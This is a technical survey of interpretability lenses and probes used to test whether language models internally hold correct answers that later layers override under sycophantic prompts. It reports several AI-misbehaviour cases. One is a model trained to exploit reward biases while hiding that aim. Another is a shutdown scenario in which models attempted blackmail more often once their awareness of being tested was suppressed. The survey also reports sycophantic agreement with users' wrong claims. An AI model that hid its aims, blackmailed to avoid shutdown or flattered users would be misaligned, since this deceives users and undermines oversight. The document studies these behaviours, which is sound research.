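Even sensible-looking readings can favour some tokens over others. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the probability that the lens gives each token over a large sample of text, and do the same for the final layer. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens gave a typical token in the model's output roughly 16 to 32 times too little probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

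A bias of this kind can look like override. If the lens always gave "positive" too much probability at layer 16 but not at the last layer, a model that answers "negative" to every film review would seem to have the correct answer at layer 16 for every positive review. Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which removes a constant bias by setting the threshold according to how probable the label usually is. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) make a similar correction in *Reading Between the Dots*. They subtract each token's average score over all examples at the same layer and position, so a token that ranks high whatever the question no longer stands out.

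The worst of these failures don't affect the original experiment with false demonstrations, since Halawi and colleagues did not use GPT-Neo, BLOOM or OPT.

### What the tuned lens repairs and what it can hide

Belrose and colleagues attribute the failures to the average contribution of the later layers and the change of coordinates between layers, both of which the tuned lens corrects for. In Pythia-12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions whose values vary so much that they dominate any comparison between layers. The states still drift gradually with depth when those two dimensions are removed.

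The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and its predictions have lower perplexity on every model family tested. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the real next token. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing evenly among 20 tokens. A lens trained on a base model also works on a fine-tuned version of it. When applied to the chat model Vicuna-13B, a tuned lens trained on LLaMA-13B did about as well on assistant conversations as one trained on Vicuna itself. This is useful because most sycophancy experiments use instruction-trained models.

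Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output, then removed them from the model's state. These directions tended to affect the model's output disproportionately too.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output instead of showing the step. Gurnee and colleagues consider it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

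A lens that skips ahead could hide an override. Suppose a user wrongly says that the element with two protons is hydrogen, and the state at layer 14 favours helium but also contains a pointer to the user's choice. Opinions stated early in a passage of ordinary text often come up again, so the lens may have learned to turn such pointers into the named answer. It would then output "hydrogen" at layer 14, and the override would look like redirected retrieval.

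The tuned lens could also show a correct answer that the model has not reached. Partway through processing a glowing film review, a model may have detected the enthusiasm without yet classifying the review. On ordinary text, the later layers would turn that enthusiasm into a word such as "positive", and the tuned lens may do the same in one step. If so, after false demonstrations it would show a correct answer at a layer where the model had only the information needed to produce one.

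This second doubt applies to the mid-layer peak that Belrose and colleagues found after false demonstrations, because they used a trained lens. The logit lens isn't trained on data, so it can't have learned such a shortcut, but the results with the two lenses come from different models. Applying both lenses to the same model and prompts would be a better check.

### Information in a form the lenses miss

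A lens can only show information as output tokens. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the user's opinion affected the last position about five layers before the logit lens showed any answer. Answers that span several tokens are also hard to read. In Barez and colleagues' example, "photoperiodism", a researcher who sees only "photo" in the readings can't tell which word it belongs to.

The information may also be at another position. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They inserted filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. At the dots, the logit lens showed the first number, then the second, and finally the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Reading only the answer position would have missed much of this.

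They then tested whether the model uses what the lens found. In a simpler task, the model had to add a number to a single fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. They took the stored information that later positions read from 100 dots in one run and copied it into a run about a different fact. The typical rank of the first run's answer among all tokens improved from 96 to 11, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The reading at the dots therefore reflects something that affects the model's answer, although the model clearly has other sources too.

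### Lens readings and probes as evidence

Halawi and colleagues defend their use of the logit lens by arguing that an accurate probe is often "a low bar to clear", especially for an easy task and a state with many dimensions. Each of GPT-J's states contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights. It can perfectly fit any labels on that many statements, even random ones, unless the states happen to be linearly dependent. The lens has no weights to fit to the task. If the lens separates two labels at some layer, a linear probe could too, but a probe may succeed where the lens fails.

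Researchers usually test a probe on new examples to guard against memorisation, but these may resemble the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks for this problem. They studied properties of words, such as part of speech, and gave each word a random label that it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorising which word has which label. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

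In an example with invented numbers, one probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, and another scores 85% and 50%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 5 and 35 points, so the less accurate probe is better evidence that the states encode the property. The control does not rule out that a probe relies on something correlated with the property. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes where possible, because a sufficiently complex one can make even an untrained network appear to implement any computation the researcher chooses.

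The reply by Halawi and colleagues is right about positive results, but their reasoning is incomplete. They argue that the lens reads along a direction the model later decodes from. However, the model decodes from that direction only at the end, and the layers in between can change the information there or leave it unused.

When a lens finds no correct answer, the model may still hold one in a form that the lens misses but a probe trained on the right examples could detect. The logit lens alone would therefore be weak evidence for the finding that models never form the correct answer when a user states a wrong opinion. The patching results also support that finding, since changing the last position's early states in the label-swapped runs had almost no effect on the answer letter.

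### How the decision score enlarges small leads

Readings can also mislead because of how researchers summarise them. Wang and colleagues rescaled the four options' logits at each layer into a decision score, with the highest set to 1 and the lowest to 0. The table applies this rescaling to two invented layers, with probabilities calculated over the four options only.

| Option | Early layer: logit | Early layer: probability | Late layer: logit | Late layer: probability | Decision score at both layers |
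|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.01 | 0.254 | 9.0 | 0.950 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 0.251 | 6.0 | 0.047 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.99 | 0.249 | 3.0 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| D | 1.98 | 0.246 | 0.0 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |

The model has almost no preference among the options at the early layer but has nearly settled on A at the late layer. Because the decision scores are identical, a chart of them would show a firm preference for A throughout. If A were correct and the model finally answered B, later layers would seem to have reversed a strong preference for A, even if A's lead had never exceeded 0.01 logits.

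One reason to rescale logits is that the same gap can mean different things at different layers. Averaging over many questions also removes random noise, so if the logits are pure noise, every option averages about 0.5. But averaging does not remove a small, consistent bias. If a user's mention of option B raises its early logit by 0.01 every time, and the other differences are smaller, B scores 1 after rescaling on every question.

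The score Wang and colleagues used enlarges small leads, which makes their result for the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B more convincing. The score was similar there for the correct option and the user's option, so there was probably no consistent lead for either. It is a much weaker measure of how strongly the model favours the user's option at layer 19, because a small lead can look large. Plotting the difference in logits next to the score would show the size of that lead.

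### The chance of a correct answer somewhere in the layers

A reader who looks at enough layers will find a correct answer in most trajectories, even if the model knows nothing. With four options and random readings, the correct one leads at any particular layer a quarter of the time. Over $n$ independent readings, the probability that it leads at least once is

$$P = 1 - 0.75^n$$

This gives 76% for five readings and 94% for ten, so finding the right answer at some layer in nine out of ten wrong responses would be unremarkable.

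The readings of a real model are not independent, because each layer adds an update to a running total and the leading option often stays the same. In a simple model of this, each layer keeps the previous leader with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the four at random. The probability becomes

$$P = 1 - 0.75\,(0.75 + 0.25r)^{n-1}$$

| Number of readings | Independent ($r = 0$) | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ |
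|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 56% | 39% |
| 10 | 94% | 77% | 53% |
| 28 | over 99% | 98% | 81% |

Correlation between layers lowers the figures considerably when we read only a few layers, and much less when we read the whole model. The figures fall a little further if we know the final answer was wrong, because the layers just before the end probably favoured the same wrong answer.

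The problem is much smaller when researchers choose one layer for a whole dataset. On 1,000 four-option questions, random readings at a single layer would score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best of ten independent layers would score about 27%. GPT-J gained 10.3 points from stopping early after false demonstrations, far too much for selection to explain, but GPT2-XL gained only about 2.7 points, which selection could explain. A monitor that searches every layer of a single response for a disagreement with the output has the larger problem and would flag many ordinary answers.

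The cleanest control is to choose the layer before seeing any results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether readings predict the behaviour of a specially trained model. It takes its layers from a range of depths that Gurnee and colleagues had reported for other models, without using its own labels. Researchers can still select layers within a range based on the results unless they also decide in advance how to combine the readings.

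If no earlier work suggests a layer, researchers can choose one on half of the questions and report its accuracy on the other half. They can also shuffle the labels, pairing each trajectory with the correct letter from a different question, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. Any success that remains is due to chance and the selection of the layer. Because shuffling keeps the real trajectories, researchers don't have to estimate how correlated the layers are.

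When a model answers a four-option question wrongly, one of the three options it did not choose is correct. If the model had worked out the answer, the correct option should lead in the middle layers more often than either of the other two unchosen options. Suppose it leads at some middle layer in 60% of wrong responses, and each of the other two does so in 50%. Only the 10-point difference is then evidence that later layers overrode a correct answer, provided that correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

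### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a new kind of lens, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), together with Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The J-lens measures how a middle-layer state affects what the model outputs at that point in the text or later.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If a researcher nudges one number in the vector at layer $\ell$, every number in the final vector shifts a little, and the Jacobian records how much each one shifts per unit of nudge. Gurnee and colleagues compute these tables on 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text. They include the effects on the final vector at the same position $t$ and at every later position $t'$, and average everything into one matrix per layer:

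$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The method reads a state by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then applying the usual normalisation and unembedding. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. The averaging used to compute $J_\ell$ separates a state's general tendency to make the model say a word from how the model uses that state in a particular prompt.

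Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens is not trained to match the model's final output, so it should be less prone to skip ahead to that output. Its advantage over the logit lens seems to vary. Gurnee and colleagues applied both to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system while hiding this aim. At the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions, "reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 tokens, while the logit lens showed neither. But on DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that both lenses located the two numbers being added and their sum at the same layers and positions, with accuracies within 2 points of each other.

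Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when an average of slopes is a good summary of what the later layers do. Let $f$ be the function that takes a state to the average of the final states from that position on. If the states at a layer follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best straight-line approximation to $f$:

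$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

A one-variable example shows why the distribution matters. Let $f(h) = h^3$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope of $f$ and the slope of the best-fit line are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the slope of $f$ is still 3 at both points, but the line through them has a slope of 1, so the average slope exaggerates the effect of $h$ threefold.

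Yan and colleagues measured this error on Qwen3-8B, along with the error from approximating a curved function with a straight line. Both errors shrink towards the last layer, which helps explain why the J-lens gives noisy readings in early layers. The best straight-line approximation also includes a constant term, which the J-lens formula leaves out.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of readable content in roughly the first third of the layers could be an artefact of the J-lens. To look for a change at that depth without using the lens, they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the model's internal state changed in step with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. So something in the model changes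 near the depth where the J-lens becomes readable, but the earlier layers may still hold content that a better lens could find.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Some of these pairs concern the word the model is about to output, and others concern a few positions that influence, or draw on, many others. The lens recovered correct intermediate concepts better when it used only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of influence but could not, because strengthening one also strengthened the other. So if "hydrogen" is the top word in a J-lens reading, the model may be about to answer "hydrogen", or the word may be there because the user suggested it.

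### Content that a model holds but does not state

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some on other Claude models. The weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models. In one experiment, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the state that corresponds to "spider" for the part that corresponds to "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

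This also bears on belief, if belief means information that a model relies on across tasks. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 question types and several kinds of subject, including months and animals, the swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. A similar test on a model that has just agreed with a user's false claim would show whether the model still uses the correct answer elsewhere.

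A word can also be readable without affecting the model's output. Given a passage in Spanish, the J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A correct answer could likewise be present in the middle layers without affecting the output.

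The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a passage with lines of even width, it broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings. When the researchers asked for the width instead, the model answered "46" and number words appeared throughout the prompt. The model evidently tracks the width in both cases, but the width shows up in the readings only when the task calls for stating it. The researchers estimate that the part of the state that the J-lens can read accounts for no more than 10% of the state's variation at any layer.

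The J-lens results also give a reason to expect reversals in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then switched in the last few to "edly", the rest of the word. They found that this switch to the next token happens generally, beginning around 92% of the way through the model. If a word leads in the middle layers and disappears in the last ones, the model may simply have switched from intermediate computation to producing its output.

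Some of what the J-lens reads, but the model doesn't say, concerns the model's own situation. In a test where a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and also finds material for blackmail, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads, although removing 28 directions at every position may disturb other processing too.

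One experiment comes close to showing a gap between belief and assertion, though it involved the model's preferences rather than its factual beliefs. The researchers found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs, then began its response with a choice of the other one. Just after this forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readings, much more than when they forced the preferred option. The model still argued for the option it hadn't preferred in 88% of cases. When the researchers forced false statements of fact, such as a wrong capital city, or choices that plainly didn't fit a person in the prompt, the model argued for them only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

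## Correct answers lost when nothing in the prompt misleads

Language models make many mistakes even when the prompt contains no false examples or user opinions to go along with, and several research groups have examined the models' layers in such cases. If correct answers are lost in later layers in these cases too, then their loss under a misleading prompt is weaker evidence that the model believes one answer but gives another to tell users what they want to hear.

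### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, half of them instruction-trained. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. Among the base models, Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost every time, while Llama split its answers about evenly among the three.

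The researchers then trained linear probes to read the count from the model's states and tested them on words not in the training set. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers in all the models. In Qwen2.5-3B, they stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The correct count was still readable at earlier layers when the model then gave a wrong one.

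This does not establish that the model had counted. Its state might encode only the spelling, with separate features for a "p" in second place and a "p" in third place, and a linear probe can add such features together to get the count.

The claim that late layers suppress the correct count is based mainly on logit lens readings. At each step, the researchers subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's final answer. The table shows how many percentage points the late components added to this gap.

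| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The gap can grow even while the correct count becomes more probable. Suppose the lens gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.02 each in the middle layers, and the model ends with 0.50 on "1" and 0.30 on "2", the correct answer. The gap grows from 0 to 0.20, although the correct answer's probability rises fifteenfold. The researchers took their readings only from about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, where the gap has to be positive at the end, so the averages don't show that the correct count ever led.

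Activation patching gives better evidence of suppression. The researchers paired prompts with different answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada", and kept pairs in which the model favoured the right count for the first prompt. They then copied the outputs of individual heads from the first run into the second. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently moved the model away from the first prompt's correct answer, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs, so it works against the right count even on prompts where the model favours that count. No head stood out as carrying letter information to the end of the prompt.

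Larger and instruction-trained versions behaved similarly, although most of the instruction-trained ones moved towards alternating between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. Since most letters in a word occur only once, "1" is a reasonable guess for a model that has not counted. The late layers may be supplying that guess when they receive no usable count, rather than overruling an earlier answer.

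### Ordinary factual errors

Factual errors are a better comparison with sycophancy, because the model may well have learned the right answer in training. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using the model's internal states as it reads the question. They trained a separate network for each layer of Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,000 questions. Performance peaked around layer 20 of 28, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.877, and gradually declined after that. The peak came around layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and around layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, where scores fluctuated a good deal from layer to layer.

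Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because the model doesn't need it to choose the next token. They compare the model to a student who senses that they don't know the answer but writes something anyway. This loss differs from override because the detector predicts whether the model will be right without having to identify the right answer. It could therefore do well on questions for which the model had no correct answer at any layer.

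The detectors also worked on other question sets without retraining, mostly scoring between 0.72 and 0.88. They must be detecting something fairly general, which could be the model's uncertainty or how obscure the question is. Either way, a decline in the last layers is poor evidence that those layers replace correct answers.

Wrong answers tend to appear early in an audio model. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a 48-layer model that accepts sound as well as text. They asked it questions about recordings, once with the sound and once with only the model's own written caption. For a recording of a roar, the model answered "lion" from the sound and "wolf" from the caption.

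For 73 recordings, the model answered correctly from the audio but incorrectly from the caption. With captions, the wrong answer typically became the leading one 12% of the way through the layers, and in 85% of cases it did so before the output layer. The captions omitted the sound needed to answer the question, so the model may never have had the correct answer in these runs. The lens is also noisy in early layers, which makes the 12% figure uncertain.

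A second comparison used 87 trivia questions that the model answered correctly when they were written but wrongly when they were spoken. The right answer was readable in the middle layers for 83% of the questions in written form and 62% in spoken form. So speech often disrupted retrieval, but the right word had still appeared in the middle layers before many of the wrong answers. The 62% may be partly due to chance, because a word apparently counts as readable if it appears just once in a band of 22 layers.

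Models that describe images can lose correct words in their later layers. In one example from *MLLM can see?* (2024), the correct words "umbrella" and "blue" lost probability sharply from layer 30 onwards and ended up less likely than words that did not fit the picture. Across the paper's examples, correct words were mostly active between layers 20 and 28. The proposed explanation is that the model's learned patterns of which words usually follow one another outweigh the information from the image.

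*Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* (2025) tests this explanation by comparing runs with and without the image. In one example, the word "and" gained probability at layer 31 in both runs, so the increase didn't depend on the image. It overtook "motorcycle", which was in the picture. But "and" makes no claim about what the image contains, so a correct word can lose its lead without making the output false. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* found that late changes also occur in correct descriptions.

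### Right in English, wrong in another language

When nothing in the prompt misleads the model, the clearest losses occur when people use it in languages other than English. In the middle layers, the logit lens often shows an English word that later layers turn into its equivalent in the output language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) measured how often this happens in four open-weight models in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* For Mandarin text, the English equivalent appeared in the layer readings for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which has the most multilingual training of the four. This was most common for nouns and verbs. Replacing the leading word in late layers is a normal part of how these models produce a sentence.

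Sometimes a model loses the correct answer as it switches to the output language. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but the model answered "Toronto", in Chinese. Across 2,619 facts, they found similar average trajectories in LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. When the models answered wrongly, the correct answer rose in the rankings during the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it during the switch to the output language.

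They also tested whether the last layers were responsible. For each language, they fitted a linear map from a late layer to the final state, using questions the model had answered correctly, and replaced the remaining layers with it. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, the map started from layer 30. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2-7B and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M. Much of the information the map uses must therefore already be in the state at that point. Translating the lens's top word from the same layers scored only 14% to 16%, so the state evidently holds more than the lens can turn into a usable answer.

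Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, estimated how often this kind of loss accounts for an error. They tested Llama-3.2-3B in six languages on 2,862 facts, such as a country's main religion or currency. The model answered correctly in the target language on 21.3% of questions. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first around layer 21, but the model did not output its equivalent in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first. So a correct answer appeared and was lost on about 17% of all questions, and none appeared on about 62%.

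Lu and colleagues then tried to correct the errors in the first group. When they asked the model only to translate the English answers, it got 56.1% right, so it could often produce the words it had missed. They averaged its states over the translation prompts and over the factual questions, and added the difference between the two averages to the state at layer 21 whenever the model answered a factual question. Among questions where the model had found the right English answer, the share it converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The improvement was larger in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in French and Spanish.

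This intervention adds a general push towards translating but no facts about any particular question, so its success is good evidence that the later layers can use the English answer. Its success also makes deception an unlikely explanation, since a signal that amounts to "translate this" was enough to recover many of the answers.

When the task is itself translation, the loss is even more common. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from three languages into 36. They counted a word as solved midway if a middle layer gave its meaning in any language other than the source, and measured what share of the final failures had reached that point:

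$$\text{TLP} = \frac{\text{words solved midway} - \text{words correct at the end}}{\text{words wrong at the end}}$$

If a model solves 300 of 400 words midway but ends with 120 correct, it had solved 180 of the 280 words it gets wrong, a share of 64%. This share exceeded half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama-3.1. For Spanish to Marathi, it reached 91% in Llama-3.1. In a smaller test on four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B solved about as many words midway as the 8B model and got more of them right at the end, but the share remained high.

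In this task, however, the "answer" in the middle layers is just the meaning of the input word. A model that is given the Spanish word for "cat" and fails to produce the Marathi word may never have learned it. Factual recall is more interesting here, because the model in the Canadian example produced the name of a different city.

Training can reduce the problem. In *PolyFact* (2026), the English form of the correct answer ranked high in the later layers of a base model, while the target-language form ranked low. After reinforcement learning that encouraged consistency between languages, the target-language form rose earlier and overtook the English one.

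### Wrong midway and right at the end

If late layers routinely revise provisional answers, they should also turn wrong answers into right ones. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied this reverse pattern in 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Deng is an independent researcher who worked alone, and most of the results come from one training run or one set of measurements.

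The main test uses 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in an element that reverses the right answer, such as a "not". The two possible answers are the same for both contexts. At each layer $\ell$, Deng takes the difference between the two answers' logits in each context and subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{DiD}(\ell) = \text{margin}_a(\ell) - \text{margin}_b(\ell)$$

Suppose that the answers are "yes" and "no", that the margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and that "yes" is correct only in context *a*. If the final margins are 3 in context *a* and −2 in the other context, the measure is 3 − (−2) = 5, and the model has distinguished the contexts correctly. If a middle layer gives margins of 1.0 and 1.5, the measure there is −0.5, so the layer favours "yes" more in the context where it is wrong. A lens that favours "yes" by the same amount in both contexts would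 not affect the measure, because the subtraction removes that bias.

Deng calls the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers the "wrong-dip". Choosing the largest reversal tends to exaggerate the dip, because random variation pushes some layers towards the wrong answer. To check the result, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and let the model finish from there. The copied states pushed the model towards the wrong answer, so the dip is not just an artefact of the lens. In Llama-3-8B, however, the dip measured 0.72 with the lens but only 0.023 with the copying test, so comparisons between model families that rely on the lens alone could be badly wrong.

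In a separate test, Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers. Accuracy on the negation task in Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 98% to 95%, but among the third of items with the largest dips, 11% changed to the wrong answer, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On a task about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The late layers are therefore needed for some correct answers but not for most. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the readings last differed from the output a little over halfway through the layers on average, so much of the correction happens well before the end.

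Instruction training affected the dip differently across model families. The table shows the dip in the instruction-trained version minus the dip in the base version, measured with the copying test.

| Model | Change in dip | Paired *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
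| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

The increase in the larger Qwen2.5 models is well beyond chance. The decrease in Llama-3-8B is less certain, because it would not be very surprising for one of nine comparisons to give a result that large by chance. Nearly all the models chose the right answer on at least 97% of the pairs, so these differences don't show in their outputs.

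Deng also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the correct outputs. The model reached 100% accuracy on new examples, but its dip in the copying test grew from 0.129 to 0.360. Training can therefore improve a model's outputs while making its provisional answers worse. Adding a penalty for wrong middle-layer readings gave the same accuracy with a dip of 0.043.

A simple reading of these results is that the "not" has not yet had its full effect on the state at the last position in the middle layers. The answer there is then unfinished, and the same may be true of some middle-layer answers that happen to be correct. The results are harder to explain if the middle-layer answer is the model's real belief. A model that favours a wrong answer midway and outputs the right one would then be asserting a truth it doesn't believe, and Deng's fine-tuning would have made the model more insincere as it became more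 accurate.

### What late layers do on any prompt

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the components known to produce late changes, an attention head in the smallest GPT-2 model. The head lowers a token's score if earlier layers favour it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may favour a second "love", and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. This usually improves predictions, because simple copying is often a mistake.

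A multiple-choice prompt contains the correct option. If that option leads in the middle layers, it meets both conditions for copy suppression, and a copy-suppression head could reduce its lead whether or not a user had expressed an opinion. This can't explain the letter-counting results, because those prompts don't contain the answer.

Other components change how confident the output is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last MLP block. These neurons increase the size of the final vector, mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores. The normalisation then shrinks the whole vector, which brings all the logits closer together. If a correct answer leads by 3.0 logits and the rescaling halves every difference, its probability against one rival falls from 0.95 to 0.82. A chart of its probability would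 show a late decline, even though the answer is still ahead and no component has added support for the rival.

Another group of neurons in the same study shifts each token's probability towards or away from its general frequency. When a model is uncertain, a shift towards these frequencies might favour a common wrong answer over a rarer right one. That could contribute to errors such as "Toronto", although the translation studies didn't test for it.

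One method for making models more truthful depends on correct answers emerging late. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", comes from a 2023 paper by Chuang, Xie and colleagues. It scores each plausible next token $x$ by how much its log-probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{last}}(x) - \log p_{\text{early}}(x)$$

For each token, the method picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. A factual answer that gains probability in the late layers then scores higher than a word that was plausible from the start. The researchers reported that this made LLaMA models more truthful on several tests.

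DoLa would make an override worse. In the hypothetical 32-layer model from the first section, the correct answer leads by 3.0 logits midway and trails by 1.5 at the end. DoLa would subtract the middle layer's scores from the last layer's, leaving the correct answer 4.5 behind. *MLLM can see?* instead proposes correcting the last layer's output with information from an earlier layer. Each method suits a different kind of error, so it isn't safe to always trust the middle layers or always trust the late ones.

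### What this means for the three explanations

The multilingual results count against the override view, which implies that correct answers should rarely disappear in ordinary errors. They include a case where a correct answer ranks first and is then replaced by one that no one suggested. Override may still be the mechanism in some of these errors, but if so, it does not require a motive.

Redirected retrieval can't explain errors made without a misleading cue. However, in the largest group of errors in Llama-3.2-3B, as in the sycophancy results, the correct answer never leads at any layer. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a user's opinion redirected the retrieval. Showing that requires evidence such as the patching experiments by Chen and colleagues, which traced the effect back to the opinion itself.

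The ordinary-processing view fits the evidence best because it predicts that some right answers will become wrong and some wrong answers will become right, and both happen. It doesn't explain the extra harm that GPT-J's late layers did after false demonstrations. None of the studies of ordinary errors compared how often answers reverse in the same model, on the same questions, with and without a misleading prompt. Such a comparison would have to count both kinds of change.

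## Models that reason in text before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, before they answer. By the time such a model answers, it may have written hundreds of tokens, and it can read all of them. A correct answer can therefore appear in one sentence of the reasoning and be lost in a later one, as well as being lost between layers.

Suppose a user asks which element has two protons and suggests hydrogen. The model writes that helium has two protons, then that the user seems to have the simplest atom in mind, and concludes that the answer must be hydrogen. A lens applied at the final token would probably show "hydrogen" from the first layer where any answer is readable, with no reversal in later layers. The model switched from helium to hydrogen earlier, in its written reasoning, where a reader can see the change.

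### Does reasoning change the leaning?

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' direct answers with their answers after written reasoning. The test set had about 3,000 questions with correct answers and about 3,000 without, such as moral dilemmas. In some prompts the user suggested an option, and in others the user reported a Stanford professor's suggestion.

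Reasoning made five of the six models less likely to abandon a correct answer for the suggested one. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right when nobody suggested an answer, it agreed with the user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. It agreed with the professor's 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% with it. Reasoning made Claude-3.5-Sonnet more likely to agree, from 8% to 17% with the user and from 16% to 25% with the professor.

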